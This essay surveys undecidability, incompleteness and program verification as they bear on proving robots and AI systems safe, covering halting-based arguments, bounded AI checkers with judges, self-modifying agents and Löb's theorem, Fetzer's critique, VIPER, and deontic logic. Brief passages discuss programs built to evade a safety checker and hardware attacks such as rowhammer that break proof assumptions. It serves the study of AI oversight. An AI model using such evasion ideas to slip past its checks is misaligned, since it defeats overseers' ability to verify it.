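For the proof, consider a program that loops forever on every input. Suppose that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, apply the argument to the opposite property instead.) Choose some program g that has the property. Given any program m and input w, one can write this program:

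```
q(x)  =  run m on w and ignore the result, then return g(x)
```

If m stops on w, q returns the same outputs as g, so q has the property. If m never stops on w, q never returns an output, so q lacks the property. Writing q only involves combining pieces of text, so it doesn't require knowing whether m stops. A procedure that decided the property would therefore decide the halting problem.

The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. Anyone can check whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines or contains a certain instruction.

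### A forbidden act

Suppose a hospital's only rule for its robot is that it must never unlock the drugs cabinet. For any program m and input w, a programmer can write a robot program that first runs m on w, with no effect on the outside world, and then unlocks the cabinet. This robot program breaks the rule exactly when m stops on w. A procedure that could sort all robot programs into permissible and impermissible ones could therefore also determine whether any program stops on any input. This is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the same construction, with an instruction that harms humans in place of the one that unlocks the cabinet.

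This argument holds even when everyone knows exactly what is forbidden, so it does not depend on moral disagreement. Replacing "unlock the cabinet" with "print the number 7" leaves the proof unchanged, and whether a program ever prints 7 is just as undecidable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden act if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program obeys the rule if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but proving the program safe would mean proving the conjecture.

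Symons and Horner argue in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (2019) that nobody can completely verify software that has to implement arithmetic. Taken literally, this conflicts with AMD's proof about division on the K5 processor. Undecidability rules out a single method for verifying all arithmetical programs or all ethical programs, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular program of either kind.

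A duty to act can be harder to check than a prohibition. If a program unlocks the cabinet, anyone who runs it for long enough will see the violation. Pérez-Acle compares this with a duty to answer every request eventually, where requests are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. One program handles request n by running m on w for n steps. It answers if m is still running and loops forever if m has stopped, so it fulfils its duty exactly when m never stops. Another program waits for m to stop before answering any request, so it fails exactly when m never stops. Since no procedure can confirm every case in which m never stops, none can confirm every case in which a program fulfils the duty, or every case in which it fails.

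For prohibitions, Pérez-Acle proves that no set of checkable rules clears every safe program. Pérez-Acle overstates this in the abstract, writing that "no safe program can be cleared for good", but clears infinitely many in the same paper, such as those that only load a number and return it.

### The engineer and the railway switch

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) turns the halting problem into a moral dilemma for a robot. The paper adapts the trolley problem, in which someone at a railway junction must choose which of two groups a runaway trolley will hit. In the paper's version, the values don't conflict and no information is missing. An engineer suspected of sabotage has written the software for a railway switch and handed over the source code. The robot should keep her in custody if any input would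 make the software send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. The code determines which choice is right, but no algorithm makes the right choice for every program she might have written.

The engineer then promises that her software always finishes in a time at most proportional to the length of its input. This excludes infinite loops but doesn't avoid the halting problem. For any m and w, she can write software that, given an input of length n, runs m on w for n steps. If m has stopped by then, the software sends the train onto the closed track, and otherwise it ends harmlessly. Every run meets the time limit, but a dangerous input exists exactly when m stops on w, because a long enough input gives m time to finish.

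The robot is in this position only because it has to be right about every possible program. A railway could refuse to install any software that comes without a proof of safety. Refusing good software does little harm, but locking up an innocent person is a serious wrong, so the railway couldn't lock up the engineer just because nobody had proved her innocent, though it could release her and still refuse the software.

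Englert and colleagues recommend requiring manufacturers of autonomous machines to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. They name ACL2 as a suitable prover. They also support a ban on autonomous weapons, and worry that governments might cite the theorem to excuse war crimes as unavoidable errors. This would be a poor excuse, because the theorem doesn't require anyone to deploy a weapon whose program they can't verify.

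### One checker and one program

For every checker, there is a program for which it gives the wrong answer or no answer. But no single program defeats every checker, because either a checker that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" will be right about it. The difficulty is knowing which one is right, and a proof can show this. Insertion sort, for instance, is written in a language that can express any computation, yet its proof covers lists of every length.

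A checker can also reject any program that lacks a proof of safety. Pérez-Acle cites the eBPF verifier, which admits extensions to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove them safe. Another example is proof-carrying code, where each program arrives with a proof for the recipient to check. ACL2 treats recursive definitions the same way.

A cautious checker always rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a program for any sound checker. The program searches for evidence of its own safety that the checker would accept, and performs the forbidden act if it finds any. Finding that evidence would therefore make the program unsafe, and a sound checker never accepts evidence that an unsafe program is safe. So the search never succeeds, and the program is safe, but the checker can never approve it. Nobody needs this program, but a checker's caution becomes a problem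 when it rejects useful ones. Programmers can often rewrite those in a form that is easier to verify.

Alfonseca and colleagues think this answer fails for a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They argue that formal verification works only for restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. But a program that can run any other program is still one specific program. The seL4 kernel can host whatever software its users install, and its developers still proved that it meets its specification. If the cabinet can be unlocked only through a small verified gate, a proof about the gate holds whatever the rest of the system computes. Deciding what the gate should block is much harder for a system that can affect the world in many ways, but that is a problem of specification, not computability.

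*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly concludes from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But the theorems show only that, for any given method of prediction, an expressive language contains some programs the method can't predict, which leaves open whether a particular AI model is one of them.

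### Machines built to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intend. They propose building systems that are certain to halt. They also assume that someone has written a "judge", a program that determines whether a given output is acceptable for a given input.

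An ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations such as addition and multiplication. If its input has L bits, one could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. An input of only 100 characters, at eight bits each, would require more than 10²⁴⁰ runs.

An easier design runs the judge on each output as the network produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns another one that the judge is known to accept. This makes it easy to prove that every output of the system passes the judge, even if no one understands the network. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute outputs may make the system less useful, and that the main difficulty is writing the judge. The guarantee can fail if the network runs inside an open-ended loop, as in many AI agents, so they suggest a counter that ends the loop after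 a set number of steps.

The title of Melo and colleagues' paper overstates their result, because halting alone doesn't make alignment decidable. The railway engineer's fast software always halts, but whether it has a dangerous input is still undecidable. The argument also needs a limit on input length, which they do assume for neural networks.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that checking one finite system doesn't help once the system rewrites its own code. No algorithm can determine, for every system and every change, whether the change preserves safety. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system that has stopped changing in any meaningful way can have a lasting certificate of safety. But a cautious check can also cover self-modification. A system could follow a fixed rule to adopt a change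 only with a proof that the change preserves safety and leaves the rule in place. The rule would block some safe changes, but it would also block every unsafe one if the proof system is sound.

Finite systems raise a more practical problem, which is computing time. Suppose a checker has to determine whether a program will perform a forbidden act within T steps. Pérez-Acle describes a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any verdict the checker reaches well before step T is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore sometimes take about as long as running the program for T steps.

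Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6% performed the forbidden act, and running each program for 128 steps caught all of them. But random programs are a poor guide to the programs that people or AI systems write, especially those written to evade a checker.

### Incompleteness and the safety of one system

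For every sound proof system with checkable proofs, there is a particular program that never stops on some input, although the system can't prove it. This is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and it follows from undecidability. If the system could prove every true statement of the form "program m never stops on input w", searching through its proofs would confirm every such case, which is impossible.

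Some researchers have hoped to use incompleteness to show that nobody can prove an advanced AI safe. According to Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought in 2006 that he had a sketch of such a proof for "friendly" AI, meaning AI that is reliably benevolent towards people, but it "wasn't solid". In a comment on that post, a reader reconstructs the argument: proving that an AI is both powerful and safe would include proving that it is powerful, which incompleteness prevents. The reader also points out, in reply to this argument, that one can assume the AI is powerful and prove only that it is safe.

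Legg (2006) published a narrower result the same year in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, finding that incompleteness limits the mathematical analysis of prediction algorithms beyond a moderate level of complexity. This restricts proofs that an algorithm predicts well, but a proof that a robot never unlocks a cabinet doesn't need to establish how well the robot predicts.

### Why a prover can't vouch for itself

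Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system with checkable proofs and enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. For example, a robot could be programmed to search through every possible ACL2 proof and unlock a cabinet only if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ACL2's logic is consistent, the robot will never unlock the cabinet, but ACL2 can't prove that it won't. A stronger system may be able to.

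In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a related theorem. A system that proves "if this system proves S, then S is true" also proves S.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a system T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", and we add "not S" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T doesn't prove S, and therefore that adding "not S" to T produces no contradiction. It has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means "not S" contradicts T's axioms, so T proves S, as Löb's theorem states.

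To prove its own soundness, a prover would have to prove, for every statement S, that if it can prove S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for statements it can already prove. If it proved this for 0 = 1, it could also prove that 0 = 1. A prover's proof of its own soundness would be worthless as evidence anyway, because an inconsistent prover can prove anything and so could produce the same proof.

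### Milawa

One prover can still be used to verify another. Jared Davis built Milawa, a prover in the style of ACL2 but with a small kernel of about 2,000 lines of Lisp. In *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (2015), Davis and Magnus Myreen report a proof in HOL4, a prover for higher-order logic, that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel implements it correctly. They combined this with a proof about the Lisp system that runs the kernel, down to the machine code. The final theorem is that Milawa never accepts a false statement as proved, assuming the processor behaves as modelled. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, but anyone who relies on the result has to trust HOL4.

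Milawa can also extend itself. Its kernel initially accepts only proofs written in very small steps, and these proofs can be extremely long. A user can define a new checker that accepts larger steps, and have Milawa prove that any theorem the new checker accepts also has a proof in the original small steps. Milawa then switches to the new checker and can repeat the process with a more powerful one. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because Milawa has to prove only that the new checker proves nothing new, not that everything it proves is true.

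*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes an agent that acts only if it can prove that the action serves its goal. The agent is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs to prove in general that whenever the successor proves an action to be good, the action is good. If both use the same proof system, Löb's theorem prevents this. The agent could trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. The paper offers only partial solutions. The problem doesn't arise in the same way for human engineers, who can trust a prover because of its track record or a mathematical argument about its logic, without needing the prover itself to supply the guarantee.

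## Whether a proof about a program says anything about a machine

Even a prover that never makes a mistake proves theorems about a description of a program, whereas a hospital robot is a physical machine. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof about the description can guarantee how the machine will behave, and that program verification is therefore impossible. Three computer scientists had reached a similar conclusion in 1979, but their reason was that nobody would ever read the proofs.

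### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer's article, *Program verification*, rests on four premises:

1. Program verification aims to guarantee, by mathematical proof, how a program will perform.
2. Proofs give certainty only about abstract objects, such as numbers and algorithms.
3. A program that runs is a physical thing. It is a pattern in a computer's memory that causes the machine to do one thing and not another.
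4. People can learn how physical things behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.

He concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". For example, the proof that insertion sort sorts every list concerns a few equations. The theorem is still true even if a laptop with a faulty memory chip runs the algorithm and returns a list out of order.

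Fetzer thought people had overlooked this because "program" can mean either the algorithm or the thing in the computer. *Program and Code*, a later reply to him, avoids the confusion by using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what the machine executes.

### Replies to Fetzer

Many researchers were outraged, and ten of them protested in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989) that Fetzer had misrepresented their goals and that verification was never supposed to provide an absolute guarantee. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), reports a calmer letter from William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, who described verification as a science that makes highly accurate predictions about running programs. Fetzer replied that he had taken the goal of a guarantee from the field's own advocates, who had endorsed it openly or implicitly.

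His main example was Hoare, who had called programming an exact science. But Hoare's sentence is about the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment", and a reader pointed out that Barwise had left out that phrase when he quoted it. Rapaport's *Can Programs Be Verified?* quotes another remark of Hoare's, that proofs about the program, compiler and hardware would allow predictions "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics", so even Hoare did not expect a proof to cover the electronics.

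Selmer Bringsjord, who sees computation as a part of reasoning, argued in 2015 that Fetzer's case refutes itself, like an argument against a rule of logic that relies on the same rule. One could develop this charge by noting that Fetzer did no experiments but reasoned from premises to a conclusion about every physical computer, including those not yet built. If deduction could establish nothing about physical things, it could not establish that conclusion either. Fetzer could answer that his conclusion is only as certain as his premises about computers, but an engineer can say the same of a theorem and its premises about the hardware.

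In a mailing-list post titled *Fetzer*, the system-safety specialist Peter Ladkin (2019) offers a counterexample to the claim that no proof can ever apply to a running program. Verification compares a program with a specification, and some specifications are true whatever happens. For example, every robot meets the requirement that it either unlocks the drugs cabinet or doesn't, and one step of logic proves it. When Ladkin used this kind of example in an earlier discussion, *Scalability of Formal Methods* (2014), the researcher Patrick Graydon objected that nobody cares about a specification that allows anything. The counterexample does refute the claim, but only because the specification rules nothing out. Once a specification forbids something, whether a machine complies depends on its hardware.

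Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, compares verification with physics in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). Newton stated three laws of motion and proved propositions from them. These propositions are theorems about a mathematical model, which physicists test by checking its predictions. Newton's laws fail for electrons but are accurate enough to land people on the moon. If Fetzer's argument ruled out program verification, it would rule out theoretical physics too.

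Fetzer's premises about proof, physical programs and experience are defensible, and together they show that a proof alone can't make anyone certain of what a machine will do. But his conclusion that verification is impossible also depends on the false premise that verification aims at such certainty. He wrote in a later online exchange that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so little disagreement remains.

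### A guarantee with an "if" in it

Fetzer's argument survives only as the claim that every guarantee about a machine is conditional. The K5 proof, for example, establishes that the processor divides correctly if the hardware adds, multiplies and rounds as the model describes. Only observation can support the claim that the hardware does this.

That support can be strong. The model of an AND gate, a basic component of a processor, is a function that gives 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A real gate has voltages that take time to settle. Bevier, Smith and Young admit that real gates don't always behave like the function, but think that anyone who dismissed the model for that would have to dismiss physical science too. Barwise adds that engineers have unusually good reasons to trust models of computers, because people designed the machines and understand how they work. He is much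 less confident about models of the people and surroundings that a system has to deal with.

The comparison with physics has a weak point. Barwise notes that approximately true axioms give approximately true conclusions if the world is "continuous enough". A small error in the assumed strength of steel usually makes a small difference to the load a bridge is predicted to carry. But in a computer, one wrong bit can turn one instruction into another, so a nearly correct model can give a completely wrong prediction.

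### Proofs that nobody reads

The earlier attack on verification came from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), who argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a proof makes a theorem credible only after other mathematicians have read it, restated it in their own terms, generalised it and used it elsewhere. For example, Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours suffice for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In a case closer to 1979, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results in topology. They exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake. A third group then obtained the American result by another route, and the Japanese group went back to think about it further.

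De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs would never get this attention, because they are long, shallow and dull: "Nobody is going to run into a friend's office with a program verification." In their view, people would have to believe such a proof blindly or not at all.

Machine checking answers most of this objection. A proof checker examines every step, however tedious, and could have found the faulty one if the two groups of topologists had written their proofs out formally. De Millo and colleagues considered automatic verifiers but thought them out of the question, and predicted that for a real program the verdict would always be "NOT VERIFIED". The proofs about the K5, seL4 and CompCert have since refuted that prediction. De Millo and colleagues also doubted that a proof would be any help once someone changed the program, but ACL2 could recheck the K5 proof after each change.

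People still have to trust the prover. Crocker (2019), in the same mailing-list discussion as Ladkin, compares how often provers produce faulty proofs with how often compilers generate wrong code. Checking a prover is also more useful than checking a single proof, because it benefits everyone who uses the prover. Many people can examine Lean's kernel, for example, while nobody will read the whole Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

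Ladkin agrees that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable but doesn't think this matters much. He recalls a talk in which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport drew the opposite conclusion from De Millo and colleagues, arguing that mathematicians often fail to check their work properly and that only people who use theorem provers really prove things. In a comment on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport says De Millo and colleagues made excellent observations. But he thinks they made readers choose between ignoring verification and accepting a completely unrealistic version of it, which he admits had quite a few supporters at the time.

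Two of their objections don't depend on who reads the proof. The first, the problem of validation, is that requirements start out informal, so the step from a requirement to a formal specification must be informal too. The second is what they call the Titanic effect, in which designers who are sure that a system can't fail remove its safeguards, so that any failure is massive. Their example is Euclid, a programming language for verified programs. Its designers made no special provision for run-time errors, because such errors "should not occur in verified programs". But a proof that assumes working hardware doesn't justify leaving out code to handle hardware faults.

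### The VIPER processor

VIPER was a British microprocessor whose sellers claimed more for it than anyone had proved. Engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed it for uses such as civil aviation and the control of nuclear power plants. They gave it few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and made it stop if it detected an error. They planned from the start to have it verified, and a team at Cambridge took on part of the verification between 1986 and 1987.

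Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), explains what that work covered. Avra Cohn had carried out the proofs herself in HOL, a forerunner of HOL4. The designers described VIPER at several levels of detail, and each level was supposed to implement the one above:

| Level | What it describes | State of the proof in Cohn's account |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | The effect of each instruction on the memory and visible registers | Standard for the levels below |
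| Major-state model | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Complete |
| Block model | Units such as the instruction decoder and arithmetic unit, and the data that passes between them | Effects of each instruction derived, but not compared with the specification |
| Gate-level design | The logic circuits | No formal proof, only a check by simulation |

The complete proof would hold even if VIPER couldn't add, because the top-level specification and the major-state model use the same expression for the arithmetic unit, and the proof doesn't depend on what that unit computes. The block model does describe the arithmetic. Cohn's proofs about it took several million elementary steps, but she had not finished them.

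By then companies were already selling the chip. Charter Technologies advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Another advertisement stated that VIPER's makers had proved the gate-level design correct. Cohn knew of no formal proof at or near that level and, like Fetzer, pointed out that a physical object cannot be proved correct. Fetzer's argument is a fair criticism of these advertisements, though not of Cohn's research. In 1991 Charter sued the Ministry of Defence over the ministry's claims about VIPER, but it went into liquidation before a court could decide what "proof" meant.

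Cohn also describes errors in the models. The top-level specification and the major-state model both contained minor mistakes that did not appear in the chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. This is a concern because the manufacturers' documents could just as easily have contained mistakes that were missing from the models. Cohn herself swapped the names of two lines when she translated a diagram of the block model into logic. She deduced plausible results from the faulty version and later found the error, but not through any systematic check.

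The top-level specification also doesn't mention resetting, although an operator can reset VIPER from outside. The proofs about the block model assume that nobody does this during an instruction. A fault in the reset circuit could therefore have reached the finished chip even if Cohn had completed every proof. She recommended that anyone who calls a system "verified" state how detailed the model is, which features it omits and what the proof assumes.

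### What engineers still test

Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would stop testing once a proof was finished. He asked Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of the seL4 kernel, what his team still tests. The team tests code that the proof assumes is correct, and versions of the kernel that the proof doesn't cover. It also measures speed and timing, and runs the kernel with various libraries and frameworks. Finally, it tests the verified code to confirm that the functions it offers to other programs are the ones people wanted. This last kind of testing, called validation, would be necessary even if every assumption in the proof were true.

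For other products, Paulson suggests tests for overheating and for attacks that lower the supply voltage. But he doesn't think testing can replace proof. A driver can judge from a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill, but software is more like a car that drives well and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Centaur's adder, for example, failed for exactly one pair of numbers.

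### Attacks on the assumptions

Attackers make conditional guarantees more fragile, because they look for the case in which an assumption is false. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, discusses an example from cryptography in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his encryption system only if they could factor a large number. Cryptographers have since sought similar proofs for other systems, and some sellers call their products "provably secure", a term that MIRI considers misleading.

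Rabin's own system shows why. In its simplest form, the sender squares the message, divides by n and sends the remainder. The receiver, who knows the two prime factors of n, uses them to find the remainder's square roots, one of which is the message. Rabin's proof shows that anyone who can find these square roots can also factor n. Suppose n is 77. Squaring 10 gives 100, which leaves a remainder of 23. Of the other numbers below 77, only 32, 45 and 67 have squares that leave the same remainder. Someone who starts with 10, asks for a square root of 23 and receives 45 can subtract 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. Receiving 32 instead gives 22, which shares the factor 11.

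An attacker can use the same calculation. If the attacker can get the receiver's computer to decrypt 23 and reveal the answer, there is an even chance that the answer will be 32 or 45, either of which lets the attacker factor n and read every message. Rabin's theorem is still true, but it doesn't protect a receiver who decrypts messages of the attacker's choice. It also doesn't establish that factoring is hard.

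Other attacks exploit the hardware. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes one called rowhammer. Suppose someone has proved from a computer's circuit diagram that a program can't change a particular memory cell. The program may still be able to alter the cell without writing to it, because rapidly changing the cells on either side can disturb its contents. A verified gate on a robot's drugs cabinet could fail in this way if the robot's permissions were stored in such a cell.

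A proof still improves security, because it rules out every attack that the model can represent. Without a proof, the attacker could also exploit ordinary programming errors, which are usually easier to find than a physical effect between memory cells. A proof also lets engineers concentrate on its assumptions, for example by using memory that detects and corrects altered bits.

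## How obligations are written in logic

The theorems about the K5, seL4 and CompCert concern what a machine does. To prove that a machine does what it ought to do, an engineer needs a formal way to write "ought". Deontic logics provide one, but some philosophers have doubted that a logic of commands is possible.

### Jørgensen's dilemma

An inference is valid if it can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Commands such as "shut the door" seem to be neither true nor false, so it is unclear how one command could follow from another. Yet people make such inferences all the time. Vranas (2010) imagines a restaurant sign that tells people not to enter unless they have a reservation and are properly dressed. Someone who tells a well-dressed visitor not to enter without a reservation can reasonably say that this command follows from the sign.

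The puzzle goes back to the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen in the 1930s. Hansen's *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* traces the view that commands have no truth value back to Aristotle, and reports that most philosophers seem to accept it. The logician Georges Kalinowski rejected it and held that norms are true or false. His position removes the puzzle, but he then has to explain what makes a norm true.

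Another answer replaces truth with satisfaction. The command "kiss me and hug me" is satisfied exactly when both of its parts are. Vranas (2008), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, argues that conditional commands need a third value, because someone who doesn't love the speaker neither satisfies nor violates "if you love me, kiss me".

A verifier can avoid the dilemma by reasoning about reports of norms. The sentence "The hospital's rules forbid the robot to unlock the drugs cabinet" is true or false whatever anyone thinks of the rules, so ordinary logic applies to it. This lets the verifier check whether a robot follows a code, but not whether the code is right.

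### Standard deontic logic

The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first formal deontic logic in 1926. According to *Mally's Deontic Logic* (Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari, 2026), his system implies that something is obligatory if and only if it is the case, a result that almost all later deontic logicians have found unacceptable. Under this system, a robot could never do wrong, because whatever it did would be obligatory.

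McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, date the field's real beginning to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. The paper treats obligation as similar to necessity, and permission as similar to possibility. One difference is that whatever is necessary is true, whereas people often fail to do what they ought to do.

The system that grew out of this work is called standard deontic logic. It writes Op for "it ought to be that p", ¬ for "not" and → for "if ... then". Something is forbidden if O¬p is true, and permitted if O¬p is false. The system adds two axioms and a rule to the logic of "and", "or" and "not":

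```
K:     if O(p → q) and Op, then Oq
D:     Op and O¬p are never both true
Rule:  if p is a theorem, then Op is a theorem
```

Logicians use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, to explain what O means. Each world has some ideal alternatives, in which everything is as it ought to be. Op is true in a world if p is true in all of that world's ideal alternatives. For example, a robot ought to report a spilled drug if it reports the spill in every ideal alternative. Axiom D holds because each world has at least one ideal alternative, and p can't be both true and false there.

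### Translation into first-order logic

This explanation also shows how to translate O into first-order logic. Let R(w, v) mean that v is an ideal alternative to w, and let p(v) mean that p is true in v. Then:

```
Op is true in w:   for all v, if R(w, v) then p(v)
p is permitted:    for some v, R(w, v) and p(v)
Axiom D:           for all w, there is some v such that R(w, v)
```

The translation contains no special symbol for "ought". Axiom K becomes a theorem, because if p → q and p are both true in every ideal alternative, so is q.

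ACL2 can handle these formulas with the witness functions it uses for other statements with "all" and "some". Let c(w) be a function that picks an ideal alternative in which p is false, if there is one. Op is then true in w exactly when this holds:

```
if R(w, c(w)) then p(c(w))
```

For a finite list of worlds, a recursive function can instead check whether p holds in each ideal alternative. ACL2 can therefore prove theorems about obligations the same way it proves theorems about lists. The user still has to specify which worlds are ideal, which is an ethical judgement.

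### Ross's paradox

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out that a logic of this kind gives a strange result. If a letter ought to be posted, then it ought to be posted or burnt:

```
1.  p → (p or q)            true by the meaning of "or"
2.  O(p → (p or q))         from 1, by the rule
3.  if Op, then O(p or q)   from 2, by K
```

Replacing truth with satisfaction doesn't help, because anyone who posts the letter has also satisfied the command "post it or burn it".

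A common defence is that the result only sounds strange, because "or" usually offers a choice. The duty to post the letter still stands, so burning it is still wrong. This defence holds as long as whoever acts on the weaker duty also considers the stronger one. But if one part of a robot's software passed only the derived duty "deliver the blood sample or destroy it" to another part, the robot could fulfil that duty by destroying the sample.

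### Chisholm's puzzle

A more serious problem concerns what van der Torre and Tan call contrary-to-duty obligations, which are in force only if someone has violated another obligation. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised it in 1963. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses an example about a promise:

1. You ought to keep your promise.
2. It ought to be that if you keep your promise, you don't apologise.
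3. If you don't keep your promise, you ought to apologise.
4. You don't keep your promise.

These four sentences seem consistent. With k for "you keep your promise" and a for "you apologise", however, standard deontic logic derives a contradiction:

```
1.  Ok
2.  O(k → ¬a)
3.  ¬k → Oa
4.  ¬k
5.  O¬a             from 1 and 2, by K
6.  Oa              from 3 and 4
7.  Contradiction   from 5 and 6, by D
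```

If we write the third sentence as O(¬k → a) to avoid this, it follows from Ok. You keep your promise in every ideal alternative, so any statement that begins "if you don't keep your promise" is true there. By the same reasoning, Ok implies that it ought to be that if you break your promise, you burn down a house. Similarly, if we write the second sentence as k → O¬a, it follows from the fourth. But in English, none of the four sentences follows from the others.

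This matters for machines because a useful ethical code has to cover what they should do when things go wrong. A hospital robot shouldn't spill drugs, but if it does, it ought to report the spill.

### Conditional duties and exceptions

The usual repair treats conditional obligation as a basic notion. O(q/p) means that it ought to be that q, given p. The logic known as system E, which Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, describe in detail, explains this with a ranking of worlds. O(q/p) is true if q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. For the promise, the ranking might be:

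```
Best    promise kept, no apology
        promise kept, apology
        promise broken, apology
Worst   promise broken, no apology
```

In the best world overall, you keep your promise. In the best world where you keep it, you don't apologise, and in the best world where you break it, you apologise. All three duties therefore hold, and they remain consistent even if you break your promise.

But in system E, you still have an unconditional duty not to apologise, even after you have broken your promise. The duty to apologise remains conditional on the broken promise. José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed a logic with separate operators for ideal duties and for actual duties, which depend on what you can still do. In their logic, you have an actual duty to apologise once it is too late to keep the promise. Their logic also needed changes, and *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*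 (2025) cites a revised version from 2022.

Other logicians use defeasible rules, which apply unless something overrides them. A hospital might require its robot to keep patients' records confidential but also to report dangerous infections, with the second rule taking priority. The duty of confidentiality then holds for an ordinary patient and lapses when a test shows a dangerous infection. In ordinary logic, by contrast, adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

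Input/output logic also starts from rules. It represents each norm as a pair (a, b), meaning "if a then b", and derives the obligations that result from a given set of facts. The pairs don't need truth values, so this approach also offers an answer to Jørgensen's dilemma.

### Conflicting duties

Standard deontic logic also produces a contradiction when two duties conflict, even if nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose a hospital requires its robot to reach every patient who calls within a minute, and two patients at opposite ends of the building call at once. Let p be "the robot reaches the first patient in time" and q be "the robot reaches the second patient in time". The hospital's requirement gives both Op and Oq. The robot can't reach both patients in time, so p → ¬q is true in every world of the model, and therefore so is O(p → ¬q). Together with Op, this gives O¬q, but axiom D doesn't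 allow both Oq and O¬q.

Dropping axiom D isn't enough to handle conflicting obligations. Under axiom K, Op and O¬p still imply Or for any r, because everything follows from p and ¬p together. In terms of worlds, the robot's situation would have no ideal alternatives, so every statement would be vacuously true in all of them.

Van der Torre and Tan prevent this by controlling the order of the steps. Suppose a robot ought to use the lift or the ramp, and ought not to use the lift. It should follow that it ought to use the ramp. But suppose instead that the robot ought to use the lift and also ought not to. Ross's step turns "it ought to use the lift" into "it ought to use the lift or hit a patient", and combining this with "it ought not to use the lift" gives "it ought to hit a patient". In van der Torre and Tan's logic, one must first combine compatible duties and only then weaken the result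 with "or". This allows the conclusion about the ramp but blocks the one about hitting a patient, which depends on weakening a duty before combining it with another.

The right logic depends partly on whether real moral dilemmas exist. If a correct code never demands the impossible, the logic can keep axiom D, and the contradiction suggests that the hospital should rewrite its rules. If the robot really has both duties, the logic must allow them to conflict.

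### Comparing logics by machine

LogiKEy, a framework that Benzmüller and colleagues built on Isabelle, lets a user test the same rules in different deontic logics. It uses a translation like the one above, but into higher-order logic. Each statement becomes a property of worlds, and O becomes a function on such properties, so a single definition of O covers every statement. Encoding system E takes about 30 lines. A separate proof on paper shows that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) did the same earlier for standard deontic logic and for Carmo and Jones's logic.

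Benzmüller and colleagues tested two of these logics on a case involving European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully, and must erase any data it has processed unlawfully. Under an agreement with its customers, it must also keep data it has processed lawfully. The company has unlawfully processed the data of a man named Peter.

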